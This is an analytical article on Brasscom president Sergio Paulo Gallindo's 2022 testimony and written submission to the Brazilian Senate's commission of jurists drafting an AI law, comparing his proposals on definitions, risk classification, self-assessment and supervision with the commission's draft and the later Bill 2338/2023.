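# Sergio Paulo Gallindo's testimony to the Brazilian Senate's commission of jurists on AI (2022)

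## The 2022 hearings and Brasscom's part in them

Sergio Paulo Gallindo is a Brazilian engineer and lawyer who in 2022 was executive president of Brasscom, the Brazilian association of information and communication technology and digital technology companies. On 29 April 2022 he testified by video before a commission of jurists that was drafting an artificial intelligence law for Brazil's Senate. On 10 June, Brasscom followed up with a 21-page written submission, and Gallindo signed the cover letter.

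Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), the verbatim transcript of the meeting, records Gallindo telling the jurists that regulation was possible and necessary but had to be "surgical". He wanted it to come late rather than early and to rely on Brazil's existing regulatory agencies. The commission finished its draft in December 2022. The draft gave some weight to codes of good practice, as he had asked, but went well beyond what he wanted on liability for high-risk systems. It became the basis of Bill 2338/2023, which was still before Congress in November 2026.

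### Three bills and eighteen jurists

In early 2022 the Senate was considering three AI bills. Bill 21/2020, a text of broad principles, had passed the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, in 2021. The other two were Bills 5.051/2019 and 872/2021. On 17 February 2022 the president of the Senate, Rodrigo Pacheco, created a commission of outside lawyers to prepare a *substitutivo*, a single text that senators could take up in place of all three.

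The commission had 18 members, all legal experts. Its president was Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, the country's highest court for most questions of federal law. Its rapporteur, the member in charge of the text, was Laura Schertel Mendes, who teaches civil law at the University of Brasília. In the letter that opens their final report, Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), the jurists said they had taken so much outside evidence because they wanted the same wide public participation that Brazil had when drafting its internet law of 2014 and its general data protection law of 2018 (the LGPD).

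The commission began work on 30 March 2022 with a deadline of 120 days. It held twelve hearing panels on 28 and 29 April and 12 and 13 May, with more than 50 speakers and more than 30 hours of discussion. The panels went from what to regulate and why, through risk, bias and transparency, to how a law would work. The tenth panel covered civil liability and the eleventh covered supervision, both in May. Gallindo gave his views on both subjects two weeks earlier, in April, on a panel about something else. The academic lawyers invited to speak on liability were not present to answer him, but some of the commission's members did.

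On 18 May the jurists reviewed the hearings and split into five drafting groups. Bruno Bioni led the group on risk categories and impact assessment (a documented study of an AI system's risks, benefits and the measures that reduce the risks). Danilo Doneda, who died before the report came out, led the group on supervision. In June the commission held an international seminar with speakers from the European Commission, the US Federal Trade Commission and several universities.

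The commission accepted written contributions until 10 June and received 102, from public bodies, companies, academics, civil society groups and individuals. Brasscom's arrived by email at 7.33 that evening. The drafting groups had already been at work for more than three weeks, but in July Pacheco gave the commission another 120 days, so the jurists had nearly six months to read it. Meanwhile, the Senate's legislative consultants produced a study of more than 600 pages on AI authorities in 31 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The commission approved its report unanimously on 1 December and addressed it to the president of the Senate on 6 December.

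### Gallindo and the companies he spoke for

Gallindo introduced himself to the jurists as both an engineer with a master's degree in computer science and a lawyer with a master's in political and economic law. He had also run AI experiments at the University of Texas at Austin in the 1990s. This background was useful before a commission of lawyers, and he drew on it to move between technical descriptions of AI and the question of how a statute should define it.

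Gallindo spoke as Brasscom's representative, not as a neutral expert, and said so at the start. He put its membership at 87 business groups, including many companies working in AI, plus institutional associates, many of them teaching institutions. Brasscom's written submission, *Considerações sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2022), describes the association as a non-profit whose members provide technology services, develop and license software, make and sell hardware, or provide telecommunications. Many of these companies would have to obey an AI law as developers or suppliers, so rules on who inspects AI systems and who pays for the damage they do would affect their costs. Gallindo framed the stakes more broadly, as growth and jobs in the sector, which could also be affected.

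Brasscom also had a history with one of the three bills. Gallindo told the commission that the association had worked "very strongly" on Bill 21/2020 and regarded it as a good bill, with room for improvement, including improvement by the commission itself. So he came to amend a text his members could live with. His list of amendments was fairly long for a quarter of an hour:

- a definition of AI that makes clear, for tax and copyright purposes, that it is software
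- a chapter setting out what the state may and may not do with AI, which he said Bill 21/2020 lacked
- a mandate for the existing regulatory agencies to examine AI in their own fields
- liability rules modelled on the LGPD
- legal recognition of good practices, governance and codes of conduct
- more public money for AI
- an advisory council drawn from several sectors of society

Near the end he said that he had presented his framework for an AI law at an earlier public hearing in the Senate, but he did not say which one. The core of the testimony was therefore a standing position rather than something he had put together for the jurists.

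The commission wrote a new draft of 45 articles instead of amending Bill 21/2020 in the way he hoped. The draft included a chapter of rights for people affected by AI systems and heavier duties for high-risk systems. It would replace three texts, including Bill 21/2020.

### Panel 5

Gallindo spoke on the fifth panel, "sectoral experiences", in the late morning of 29 April. Its assigned topics were public security, public policy, innovation in industry, digital transformation in companies and the protection of children. Bioni and another member of the commission, Thiago Sombra, moderated. Each speaker had 15 minutes.

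The official minutes, Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), list five participants. Pedro Hartung of the Alana Institute, which defends children's rights, spoke first and asked the jurists to consider children in every article of the law rather than in one chapter. Crisleine Yamaji of Febraban, the bank federation, worried that too broad a definition of AI would cover software banks had used for years. Gianna Sagazio of CNI, the national confederation of industry, called for caution on both sides and said her organisation was still working out a position with its companies. Gallindo spoke fourth. Bruno Jorge of ABDI, an industrial development agency with links to the Ministry of Economy, spoke last in the round and later argued for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a technology under supervision and special rules.

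Three of the five speakers represented business associations, and Hartung was the only one from civil society. The commission had planned a different mix of speakers. Its invitation list for the panel included Mariah Rafaela Silva, a researcher at the Fluminense Federal University and at O Panóptico, a project that tracks facial recognition in Brazilian policing. Sombra also announced Pablo Nunes and a "Dra. Jaqueline" when opening the session. None of the three spoke. Bioni later acknowledged that the panel lacked the person who could have contributed on public security.

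Because of this gap, Bioni had to put his question about the European Union's proposed limits on remote biometric identification in public spaces to the panelists who had turned up. Gallindo, the head of a technology association, answered first, offering what he called a personal conjecture. Hartung disagreed with him about the technology's reliability, and Yamaji defended its use in banking. But nobody on the panel had come to present evidence about police use in Brazil. Estela Aranha, a member of the commission, said during the questions that the subject had received less attention than it deserved.

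### Speech, answers and written text

The evidence for Gallindo's position comes in three forms, and they do not carry the same weight.

Gallindo hurried through a prepared statement on behalf of Brasscom, ran over time and apologised. He used slides, at one point telling the jurists what they were "seeing here", but the transcript records only his words. Aranha told him afterwards that he had gone very fast and had named one of his main ideas, regulation after the fact, without developing it. The transcript also has small errors. For example, the stenographers attributed the opening words of Panel 5 to Bruno Jorge, when the speaker was obviously Bioni, the moderator.

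Gallindo explained himself best in his answers to questions, where he also spoke least for Brasscom. On facial recognition, he said the view was his own and not properly Brasscom's. When Sombra asked whether he saw existing rules that would clash with a new AI law, he said no, but candidly called this a precarious answer because Brasscom had not looked into it. It would therefore be a mistake to quote his "no" as the industry's finding.

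Brasscom's June submission is more considered than the speech. It gives the association's position throughout, follows topics from the commission's work plan and includes definitions and reasons missing from the speech. In the cover letter, Brasscom also asked the commission to keep talking to the companies that work with the technology and to report back on what it made of the contributions. Where the speech and the submission differ, the submission is the better guide to what Brasscom wanted, though Gallindo's speech and answers are better evidence of his own thinking.

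### What became of the draft

Pacheco introduced the commission's draft as Bill 2338/2023 in May 2023, and the Senate passed an amended version on 10 December 2024. The bill then went to the Chamber, where a special committee held hearings during 2025. In June 2026 the committee's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, wanted an understanding with the Senate before any vote, according to Lins (2026) in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Agreeing first is practical because any changes the Chamber makes to a Senate bill go back to the Senate. By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after that year's elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo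 legal* (2026). On 5 November, Caldero (2026), in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, described the bill as still before the Chamber and said it would make AI developers pay copyright holders. By then, more than four years and two elections after Gallindo testified, Congress had not settled his argument about when to regulate. It is unclear whether the Chamber has acted since.

### The terms of the argument

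Nearly everyone at the hearings favoured risk-based regulation, in which the rules for a use of AI get stricter as the harm it could cause becomes more likely or more serious. They disagreed about who should decide which uses are risky, and about what should follow from that decision.

Three liability rules were under discussion. Under fault-based liability (*responsabilidade subjetiva*), the party that caused harm pays only if it was at fault. Presumed fault is the same rule with the burden of proof reversed, so the defendant must prove it was not at fault. Under strict liability (*responsabilidade objetiva*), the party that caused harm pays regardless of fault. If a hospital's diagnostic system misses a tumour, a patient suing under the first rule has to show that somebody was careless, which may be very hard when the error lies inside a model the patient cannot examine. Presumed fault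 shifts that difficulty to the hospital or its supplier. Under strict liability, the patient has to show only that the system caused the harm. The commission's draft applied either presumed fault or strict liability, depending on the risk.

The other pair of terms, ex ante and ex post regulation, is harder to pin down. Brasscom's submission distinguished them by when the rule is made. A regulator introduces ex ante rules before any unwanted behaviour has occurred, in order to discourage it. Ex post rules come after a market failure or distortion has emerged and there is enough evidence of its costs.

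Lawyers often use the words differently, to mark when a rule takes effect. At the hearing, Aranha called licensing ex ante because a company needs the licence before it can operate, and liability ex post because it follows the damage. The jurists used the words in the same sense when they described their draft as a mixture of provisions that apply ex ante and ex post. If Congress passes a liability rule for AI before a particular kind of accident has ever happened, the rule is ex post in Aranha's sense and ex ante in Brasscom's. So two people can both say they support ex post regulation while one wants a statute now and the other wants to wait. Gallindo argued for waiting in his speech, telling the jurists to let the technology mature and to regulate as the need appeared.

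## Regulating uses of AI, and the case for waiting

An AI law has to define what it covers before anyone can debate how strict it should be or when to pass it. Gallindo addressed the definition early in his speech.

### What counts as AI

Gallindo told the jurists that technical and legal definitions serve different purposes. As a technical approximation, he said that AI rests on algorithms, heavy computing power and abundant data. He added that AI comprises several methods, each of which needs its own precautions. None of this would work as a clause in a statute, so for legal models he turned to the OECD's definition, which he called rather ethereal, and the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI regulation, which classed AI as software and listed the techniques it covered in an annex.

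Gallindo wanted Brazil to copy the classification of AI as software. The country had been through disputes over double taxation of software and over copyright, and he thought the new law should settle the matter by stating explicitly that AI is software. He was less keen on the list of techniques, because he thought laws should stay out of technical detail and that a list was not the best way to draft one. But he accepted it as an exception that AI seemed to require, and suggested safeguards so that the list would not hinder the technology's development.

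Six weeks later, Brasscom recommended the OECD definition, which Gallindo had found ethereal. It covers any machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Brasscom chose it largely for commercial reasons, since products and certificates can cross borders more easily if countries share a definition. The association still wanted the law to describe AI as software. It also wanted to exclude plain automation, because a program that follows coded rules always does the same thing in the same circumstances, while a system that learns from data is harder to predict.

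The OECD wording does not mention learning, so it covers a set of hand-written rules that recommends whether to grant a loan. Brasscom would have needed an extra clause to get the exclusion it wanted, and Bill 21/2020 already had one. *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial*, the submission by Silva, Rodrigues and colleagues for the research institute IRIS, also supported excluding automation that cannot learn, as well as the bill's open-ended list of techniques. It criticized the bill for defining only one term, when the European proposal defined 44. Without separate terms for suppliers, operators and users, it is difficult to give each of them duties.

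The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised a more basic objection at the commission's international seminar in June, which Senado Federal records in the final report. He imagined two systems that always make the same decisions, one using AI methods and the other not, and asked whether the law should regulate only the one that uses AI. Someone refused a loan has the same grievance either way. This objection counts more against excluding automation than against the software label.

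The jurists eventually chose a fairly broad definition. Article 4 of their draft covered computational systems designed to infer how to reach a set of objectives, using machine learning, or logic and knowledge representation, or both. The definition therefore included a short list of techniques, but "logic and knowledge representation" covers many rule-based programs. The article did not exclude automation or describe AI as software.

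### Naming the risky uses

Gallindo defined "risk" as the potential to cause damage. He thought it reasonable for a law to name activities where the damage would be grave, as the European proposal did. But he opposed rigid definitions of "high risk" and "low risk", because what belonged in each category would change as the technology developed.

Brasscom took a harder line in June. It wanted the law to cover only high-risk systems, but not to define in advance which activities were high-risk. The answer would depend on context, scale and likelihood, and companies would work it out for their own systems. Shortly afterwards, Brasscom asked the law to state explicitly that low-risk uses were exempt, and supplied examples:

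- improving industrial and technical processes
- protecting networks from attack
- detecting fraud
- detecting money laundering
- anticipating customers' complaints
- measuring the audiences of websites and devices

These two requests are hard to reconcile, because if risk depends too heavily on context for a statute to declare hiring software high-risk, the same is true of declaring fraud detection low-risk. Brasscom limited the first item to settings that are not high-risk, but it attached no condition to money laundering, where AI is a poor example of a harmless use. At the April hearing, Aranha had already pointed out that the predictive systems banks use against money laundering and terrorism supply information to criminal investigations, according to Senado Federal's transcript. A mistake in one of these systems could lead to someone losing their liberty, as could a mistake in a police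 system.

A better argument for flexibility comes from an example that Gustavo Xavier de Camargo of P&D Brasil, an association of Brazilian technology manufacturers, repeated from the previous day's hearing: a driverless vehicle sowing seed on a farm poses a very different risk from a driverless car on a street. A list that simply included "autonomous vehicles" would cover both in the same way.

The commission still wrote a list, but it was a list of purposes, some with conditions. Article 17 of the draft named 14 high-risk purposes, including recruitment, credit scoring, access to essential services, medical diagnosis and biometric identification. Autonomous vehicles counted only where their use could endanger people, which addresses the farm example. Under article 18, the authority in charge of the law could add new uses that met at least one of nine criteria, such as large scale, irreversible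 harm or effects on a vulnerable group. It would first have to consult the sector's regulator, hold public hearings and analyse the impact of the change.

This list was less rigid than the one Gallindo had feared. However, article 18 provided only for identifying new cases, not for removing a use that had proved harmless, so his objection still has some force on that point. The draft did not list as high-risk any of the uses Brasscom wanted to exempt, but the law still covered them, because basic rights and general governance duties applied to systems of every risk level.

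Bill 2338/2023 included the commission's list of high-risk uses when it was introduced in Congress. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 still contained such a list, which regulators could extend.

### The case for waiting

Gallindo argued for waiting in only a few sentences of his speech. He said that advanced countries legislate late to stimulate innovation. In his view, Brazil could and should regulate, but surgically and as far as possible ex post, letting the technology mature and adding rules as they became necessary. When answering questions, he added that AI is a general-purpose technology, so it makes no sense to choose one kind of rule for all of it in advance.

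Gallindo claimed that advanced countries had mostly not legislated on AI yet, and that they were waiting in order to stimulate innovation. The first claim was fair in April 2022, and João Paulo Cândia Veiga, a professor at the University of São Paulo, told the commission the same thing. But the European Union had proposed a detailed law a year earlier, and Gallindo had just borrowed from it. He gave very little support for the second claim, and parliaments can also be late to legislate because they are slow. He cited a US executive order that called on existing agencies to deal with AI, which shows who regulates AI in the United States but not that waiting produced any innovation.

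Brasscom argued in its submission that people who write rules before a problem appears have to rely on forecasts, and that their own biases and interests can influence the rules. It said such rules tend to be rigid, may fit one sector while ignoring the others, and may prove useless or stifle a technology that is still developing. Brasscom instead proposed "responsive regulation", which it described as a pyramid, with self-regulation at the base for most situations and state commands and penalties at the top for cases that strictly need them. It said Brazil's telecommunications and electricity agencies were already adopting this model. Several speakers at the hearings also favoured it, though another witness, Rafael Zanatta, warned against importing its concepts and buzzwords.

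The case for waiting soon gained some support. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the day before the commission approved its report. A list of purposes is not well suited to a system that people use for almost anything, and the draft's provision on classifying general-purpose systems only required suppliers to assess the purposes they had indicated. With another year, the jurists could have written a better draft.

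But the same episode shows the problem with waiting for AI to mature, because the technology kept changing afterwards. Gallindo offered no test for when it would be mature enough. Brasscom wanted sufficient evidence of a market failure's costs before rules were introduced, but did not say how much was sufficient or who would collect it. If companies have no duty to document or report problems, that evidence may come slowly, and people will continue to be harmed in the meantime.

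Other business groups made a similar case on the day Brasscom sent its text. Gutierrez and Vainzof (2022) wrote *Contribuições do setor empresarial aos trabalhos da Comissão de Juristas* for 18 bodies, not including Brasscom, that represented software companies, hospitals, retailers, credit bureaus and others. These groups asked for self-regulation by default and warned that a restrictive law could deter foreign investors. They also wanted the definition of risk to be "ex-post e não ex-ante". They seem to have meant that regulators should judge risk in the context of an actual application, which is yet another sense of those two terms.

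The 18 bodies were more consistent than Brasscom about lists, since they wanted no risk parameters in the statute and did not propose a list of exempt uses. They preferred to leave the classification to regulators rather than to companies. They wanted Congress to pass a law of general principles right away, with some compulsory procedures for high-risk systems. Both submissions therefore favoured passing a light statute immediately and waiting to write most of the detailed rules.

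### The power stations

Aranha asked Gallindo to explain what he meant by ex post regulation, and set out a reason to doubt it. She drew on Julia Black, a British scholar of regulation, for the idea that the right rule depends on who bears a risk and whether anyone can compensate for the harm. Her summary amounts to four cases:

| | Harm that can be compensated | Harm that cannot be compensated |
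|---|---|---|
| **Risk to individuals** | Mainly liability after the damage | Licensing, monitoring and continuous enforcement, as with threats to life |
| **Risk to society as a whole** | Rules in advance plus remedies afterwards, because individual consent is not enough | The strictest advance rules, extensive testing and sometimes a ban, as in public security |

AI has uses in all four boxes. So how, she asked, could anyone settle on one form of regulation beforehand?

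Gallindo replied that everything she had said fitted his view. He compared hydroelectric and nuclear plants, which both generate electricity but carry totally different levels of risk and need different treatment. AI will be present in both, and he said its use determines what a country can allow and regulate after the fact, and what needs greater care and other rules. Aranha thought they agreed that the law should regulate uses rather than the technology, with the full range of tools available.

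They did agree on that, but Gallindo had conceded a lot to reach that agreement. Reactors need safety rules before nuclear power matures. Once he accepted that some uses of AI resemble reactors, somebody had to identify those uses before an accident, which is what a high-risk list is for. His hydroelectric example also works against him. Brazil requires an environmental licence before construction of a large dam starts, so his example of the lighter approach is also ex ante regulation.

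Some of the agreement also came from a change of subject. Gallindo discussed when the state should make rules in his speech, then answered Aranha's question about which uses need precautions in advance. The panel ended before anyone could ask him which uses of AI he would put in the reactor category.

### Facial recognition as a test

Gallindo had already discussed one candidate for regulation, live biometric identification in public spaces, in answer to a question from Bioni. He noted that the proposed European restriction had exceptions, then gave his own view rather than Brasscom's. He called continuous monitoring of the whole of society "unthinkable" because it violated privacy and freedom of movement. He considered the technology acceptable in a criminal case with a judge's approval, and even very important given the level of crime in Brazil. He thought Brazil's existing safeguards for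 criminal prosecutions could be largely sufficient if they were amended to cover AI, and that the law should also specify what the state may not do.

This is an ex ante rule in both of the senses that Brasscom and Aranha used. Gallindo did not propose waiting to legislate until police forces had tried mass surveillance and the damage was clear.

Hartung objected that a judge's approval does not address the main problem, which is whether the technology identifies the right person. He cited a University of Essex study as finding a failure rate of about 89%. He was probably thinking of Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray's 2019 report on trials by London's Metropolitan Police, but the figure usually quoted from that report is 81%. The system produced 42 matches, and the researchers could confirm only eight as correct. The 81% is the share of matches they could not confirm, not the share of all scanned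 faces that were misidentified. Hartung's objection still holds at the lower figure, because a warrant does not correct a wrong match and the person stopped still has to defend themselves against it.

The commission's draft came close to Gallindo's position but added conditions. Article 15 allowed the authorities to use continuous remote biometric identification for public security only if Congress had passed a specific federal law and a judge had authorised the use in connection with an individual criminal prosecution. It also limited the use to crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, searches for victims or missing people, and crimes in progress. The federal law would also have to require a public official to review each match before acting on it, which partly addresses Hartung's concern.

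Brasscom had argued from the Constitution that every use of AI should be allowed unless a law expressly prohibits it. The jurists reversed that default for this kind of surveillance, which the police could not use until Congress passed a separate law allowing it.

### Growth, and the cost of not using AI

Gallindo also argued for restraint because of what Brazil stood to lose. He told the commission that the technology sector had reached 6.9% of GDP in 2021 and employed 1.9 million people, having hired a record 198,000 that year. These figures cover the whole sector, not just AI. He also said public investment in AI was only 1.3% of what businesses were spending. This has little to do with when to regulate, though it may be a good argument for more public money.

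The largest figure in Brasscom's submission is an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion, or 14%, to global GDP by 2030, including $0.5 trillion in Latin America. Even if this projection is right, it doesn't show how much of that gain a given set of rules would prevent. Estimating that would require comparing investment under stricter and looser rules, and Brasscom offered no such comparison. It did ask the commission to carry out a full assessment of the economic impact of regulating AI, which was a reasonable request.

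The jurists started from the opposite premise. In the letter that opens their report, they denied any trade-off between protecting fundamental rights and creating new economic value, and argued that predictable rules would give companies the legal certainty to innovate. Camargo had told them much the same on behalf of the manufacturers he represented. The draft also included some direct help for innovators, such as supervised testing schemes and a copyright exception for certain kinds of data mining. But the letter contains no measurements either. "No trade-off" is too strong as a general claim, since an impact assessment costs money and a ban on a product removes its revenue. It would be more useful to compare those costs with the harm the rules prevent.

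Gallindo's own figures show that the sector's hiring reached a record in 2021, the first full year after the LGPD took effect. That broad law, which imposes duties on nearly every company that handles personal data, did not stop the sector from growing. But this is weak evidence about the law's effect on hiring, because the pandemic was also pushing up demand for digital services, and nobody knows how many people the sector would have hired without it.

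Brasscom's stronger economic argument, which does not depend on a trillion-dollar projection, was that regulators should compare an AI system with the process it would replace, not with perfection. People forgive human mistakes more readily than a machine's, so a regulator may block a flawed system that would still do better than the people doing the job now. If the system is better at a task that saves lives, refusing to use it also does harm. The argument is sound, and the commission's draft did require impact assessments to record a system's benefits as well as its risks. But it only works when someone has measured how the system and the existing process perform. If people's lives depend on the system, that has to happen before it goes into use.

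## Who assesses and supervises risk

In his speech, Gallindo asked Brazil's regulatory agencies to lead the analysis of AI's impact, each in the field it already supervised. A scheme for companies to assess their own systems appears only in the written submission, where Brasscom (2022) compared it to the data protection impact reports that companies prepare under the LGPD.

### How a company would assess its own system

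Under the scheme, the law would set general criteria for high risk and companies would apply them in four stages:

1. **Pre-assessment.** The company does a short check against the criteria. If there is obviously very little risk, it can stop there.
2. **Full assessment.** The company estimates how severe and how likely the harm is, for individuals, groups and society. It looks at how far humans are involved and review the results. It also estimates the benefits, and what people would lose if it did not use AI.
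3. **Mitigation.** The company documents and applies safeguards, such as better training data.
4. **Residual risk.** The company judges the risk that remains. If that risk is low, it may treat the system as falling outside the law's high-risk criteria.

Brasscom wanted the law to cover only high-risk systems, so the fourth stage would decide whether the law applied. A system's benefits were not supposed to change its risk category directly, but a company could cite them as a reason to go ahead despite the risk. Brasscom also wanted the state to ban a use only after a concrete analysis had found that the benefits did not make up for the risks.

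Brasscom argued that systems that do not deal with people directly carry less risk, and often none. Its examples included software that analyses weather data, factory defects or the condition of roads. Most of these would presumably stop at the first stage. But the argument relies heavily on privacy, which is only one of the risks. Software that misjudges the condition of a road could contribute to a crash even if it holds no personal data.

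To illustrate the last stage, suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants for a supermarket chain. The ranking affects who gets an interview, so the company goes on to a full assessment. It finds that applicants over 50 reach the shortlist 12 percentage points less often than younger applicants with similar experience. The company retrains the software on better data and has a recruiter check a sample of the rejections, and the gap falls to four points. The company decides that the residual risk is low and that the law's high-risk duties no longer apply.

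The safeguards helped a lot in this case. But if 10,000 people over 50 apply each year, a gap of four percentage points still means 400 fewer of them on the shortlist. Under Brasscom's scheme, the company selling the software would decide whether that is acceptable.

### Why Brasscom trusted companies to do it

Brasscom gave three main reasons. Checking before release that a system meets legal requirements can be very expensive and discourage innovation. The risk model under discussion in the European Union was too complex for most organisations and hard to apply. Organisations that develop and use AI can best judge the risks of their own activities.

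The submission gave no figures for the first two claims. The third is partly right, because the maker of the hiring software knows what data went into it and how it performed in tests. But the maker knows much less about what happens to the people the software rejects, and it has a financial interest in the result of a risk assessment.

Brasscom also made a point about incentives, which I think is its most persuasive, was it not for one problem.

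Companies will invest more in safeguards if doing so reduces their regulatory burden, whereas a fixed risk category imposes the same paperwork on careful and careless developers. But a company can also reach a finding of low risk by assessing itself leniently, which costs less than improving the system.

The main objection is that a company would decide whether the law applies to it. Self-classification is not absurd in itself, since taxpayers also work out what they owe, but the tax office can check their returns. Brasscom did not say who would receive a company's assessment or who could overturn it.

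### Certificates, codes and an assessment of the law itself

Independent certification would partly answer the objection. Brasscom proposed that an outside body could check a company's measures and issue a certificate. Any certifier with international recognition, for example from the International Accreditation Forum, would qualify. Certifiers could draw on international standards, several of which were still in preparation. Brasscom also pointed to a draft risk framework from the US standards institute NIST.

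However, certification would be voluntary, and a company that had already decided that the law did not cover it would have less reason to seek it. A certificate may also show only that the company followed a sound procedure, not whether a four-point gap is acceptable. Brasscom hoped to attract companies with rewards, including an advantage in public contracts and more opportunities to use and share data. Its answer would have been better if it had required an outside check before a company could leave the high-risk category.

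Brasscom also wanted to leave the details of the assessments to industry-led codes of conduct, standards and certification schemes. These can change faster than a statute, which is an advantage when the technology is moving quickly. But companies would then both write the assessment method and apply it.

Brasscom asked for an economic assessment of the law itself, basing its request on Brazil's Economic Freedom Law of 2019. It also asked the commission to identify the market failures it meant to correct and check whether its rules might create new ones. The table of contents of the Senate's final report lists no economic assessment of the draft. Article 35 of the draft required an impact analysis before the future authority issued its own rules, so those rules would have received more economic scrutiny than the law itself.

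### The regulatory pyramid

Brasscom's wider model was responsive regulation, a pyramid with self-regulation at its base. The idea comes from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. In their version, a regulator usually starts with persuasion, escalates to warnings and penalties if a company does not cooperate, and eases off when it does.

Brasscom kept the warnings and fines but mostly used the pyramid to divide the subject matter between companies and the state. It cited the risk levels in the European proposal as an example of the approach, but those levels depend on how a system is used, and a very cooperative company can still run a dangerous system. Rony Vainzof, who also co-wrote the joint business submission, was closer to the original when he told the commission that the regulatory strategy should fit the companies' behaviour.

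A regulator can move up the pyramid only if it can see what companies are doing and can punish them. Brasscom's two Brazilian examples, the telecommunications agency Anatel and the electricity agency Aneel, have these powers over the companies they regulate. No comparable agency oversees the maker of the hiring software, so only the base of the pyramid is available in that case.

### Existing agencies or a central authority

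Gallindo thought Brazil could combine the European and American approaches. According to the Senate's transcript, he attributed Europe's centralised model to the relationship between the EU and its member states. The United States had called on its existing agencies to deal with AI. He said Brazil already had the central element, because article 22 of the Constitution covers informatics, and that it also had specialised agencies. His clearest example was the health regulator Anvisa, which he said was better equipped than any other part of government to analyse AI in health.

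Anvisa is a good example because its staff already evaluate medical devices and are well placed to judge whether a diagnostic system works. The constitutional argument is weaker. Article 22 gives the federal government the power to legislate on informatics, which stops each state from writing its own AI law, but it does not make Anvisa and the central bank interpret a federal law in the same way.

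Virgílio Almeida, a professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, warned that a new agency would be very hard to staff because the market wanted the same people. The lawyer Ana Paula Bialer added that it would also be difficult to fund. According to Senado Federal's report, most speakers at the hearings favoured sectoral regulation, though some also wanted general coordination. Ivar Hartmann of the business school Insper disagreed and called for a specific, independent AI agency.

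In the written contributions, the law school FGV Direito SP argued for an agency that could reduce the gap between what companies know and what everyone else knows without exposing trade secrets. This bears directly on self-assessment, because the agency could, for example, read the test results for the hiring software even if the company had good reasons not to publish them.

Business representatives at the hearings also disagreed with one another on the question. Gustavo Xavier de Camargo of P&D Brasil, the manufacturers' association, wanted the law to settle the regulatory model. He saw a role for a central body that would set basic rules and coordinate the sector regulators, but left open whether one would be created. According to the Senado Federal's transcript, he argued on commercial grounds that courts take a long time to settle what a law means and that a regulator can shorten that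 period of uncertainty. He praised the data protection authority, the ANPD, for doing this kind of work.

Crisleine Yamaji of the bank federation Febraban, by contrast, warned against arrangements that would punish a company twice for the same conduct, since banks already answer to the central bank. She also doubted that Brazil was ready for a body to lead on AI. But she pointed out that most Brazilian businesses have no sector regulator, and that banks compete with newer financial firms under different rules. This complicates Gallindo's model, because if only the existing agencies supervise AI, a bank may face checks that a less regulated competitor avoids.

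### The advisory council

Gallindo proposed that a council with members from several sectors coordinate the agencies. It would be modelled on the Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which he called a great success. He thought this council and the existing agencies together would provide adequate governance at a feasible cost.

The written version was more specific. Brasscom wanted government, business and civil society to have equal representation, and considered it very important for agencies such as Anatel and Aneel to take part. The council would:

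- promote studies on AI
- issue recommendations on standards, governance and security
- propose research and development programmes
- take part in national and international technical forums

Unlike Brasscom's three-way split, CGI.br gives the scientific community its own seats. A bigger limitation is that the council could only advise. If Anvisa and another agency disagreed about a product, the council could recommend a solution but not impose one. Raquel Lima Saraiva, who also opposed a new AI authority, told the commission that a council of this kind needed independence and the ability to put its decisions into effect.

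### What the jurists wrote

The commission's draft kept a large role for companies but added outside checks. Under article 13, the supplier would classify every system before release and keep a record even if it found no high risk. Unlike Brasscom's scheme, the draft would let the authority reclassify the system, order an impact assessment and penalise a false or incomplete classification.

| | Written submission | Commission's draft |
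|---|---|---|
| **First classification** | The company | The supplier, subject to reclassification by the authority |
| **Low residual risk** | The company may treat the system as outside the high-risk criteria | The company records it, but a listed use stays high-risk |
| **Who sees the assessment** | Not specified | The authority receives it, and the public sees the conclusions |
| **Supervision** | Sector agencies and an advisory council | A central authority working with sector agencies |

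The draft listed recruitment as a high-risk use, so the hypothetical hiring software would have stayed high-risk even after the gap fell to four points. The company would have needed a functionally independent team with technical, scientific and legal knowledge to assess it. The authority could also decide when outsiders had to do or audit the assessment. The conclusions would go into a public database, with trade secrets protected, and the company would have to keep the assessment up to date throughout the system's life.

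These duties were heavier than Brasscom wanted, but they did not amount to a licensing requirement. Rodolfo Avelino, also of Insper, had argued that a system should have to pass an evaluation before going into use. The draft required the company to assess a high-risk system and notify the authority, but the company did not generally have to wait for approval. The draft also allowed the authority to set different conditions for small companies and startups.

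Brasscom wanted assessments of harm to depend on conclusions a company could reach with reasonable certainty, but under article 24 of the draft, companies would have had to consider incomplete and even speculative evidence of harm that would be irreversible or hard to reverse. Waiting for reasonable certainty is risky when nobody can undo the damage, but "speculative" is a very low standard, and the draft did not specify how much weight such evidence should carry.

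Brasscom also opposed requiring human oversight of every system, citing simple ones that read water meters and others too complex for a person to follow. It warned that a human supervisor can create a false sense of security. The draft required oversight of high-risk systems by people who could override or stop them. Companies also had to make these supervisors aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much, which partly addresses Brasscom's warning.

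Brasscom got more of what it wanted on codes of conduct. Article 30 of the draft let companies and their associations write the codes, and let the authority treat voluntary adherence as a sign of good faith when deciding on penalties. The codes would supplement the legal duties but could not replace them.

The jurists' position on supervision was closest to P&D Brasil's. The executive branch would designate a central authority, not necessarily a new agency, to coordinate with the sector regulators through a permanent forum. The authority could suspend a system or impose fines of up to R$50 million per infraction, capped at 2% of Brazilian revenue for private companies. Febraban got only part of what it wanted. The authority would have to take account of final administrative penalties for the same act, but Senado Federal's text of the draft also left penalties under other laws in place, so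 a bank could still face two penalties.

### The later bill

The version of Bill 2338/2023 that the Senate passed in December 2024 moved some way towards Gallindo's model. It gave sector regulators the leading role in their own fields and made the ANPD the coordinator of a national system. The ANPD would also cover activities that have no sector regulator, such as the use of hiring software. The bill added a committee of experts and scientists and a council for cooperation between regulators.

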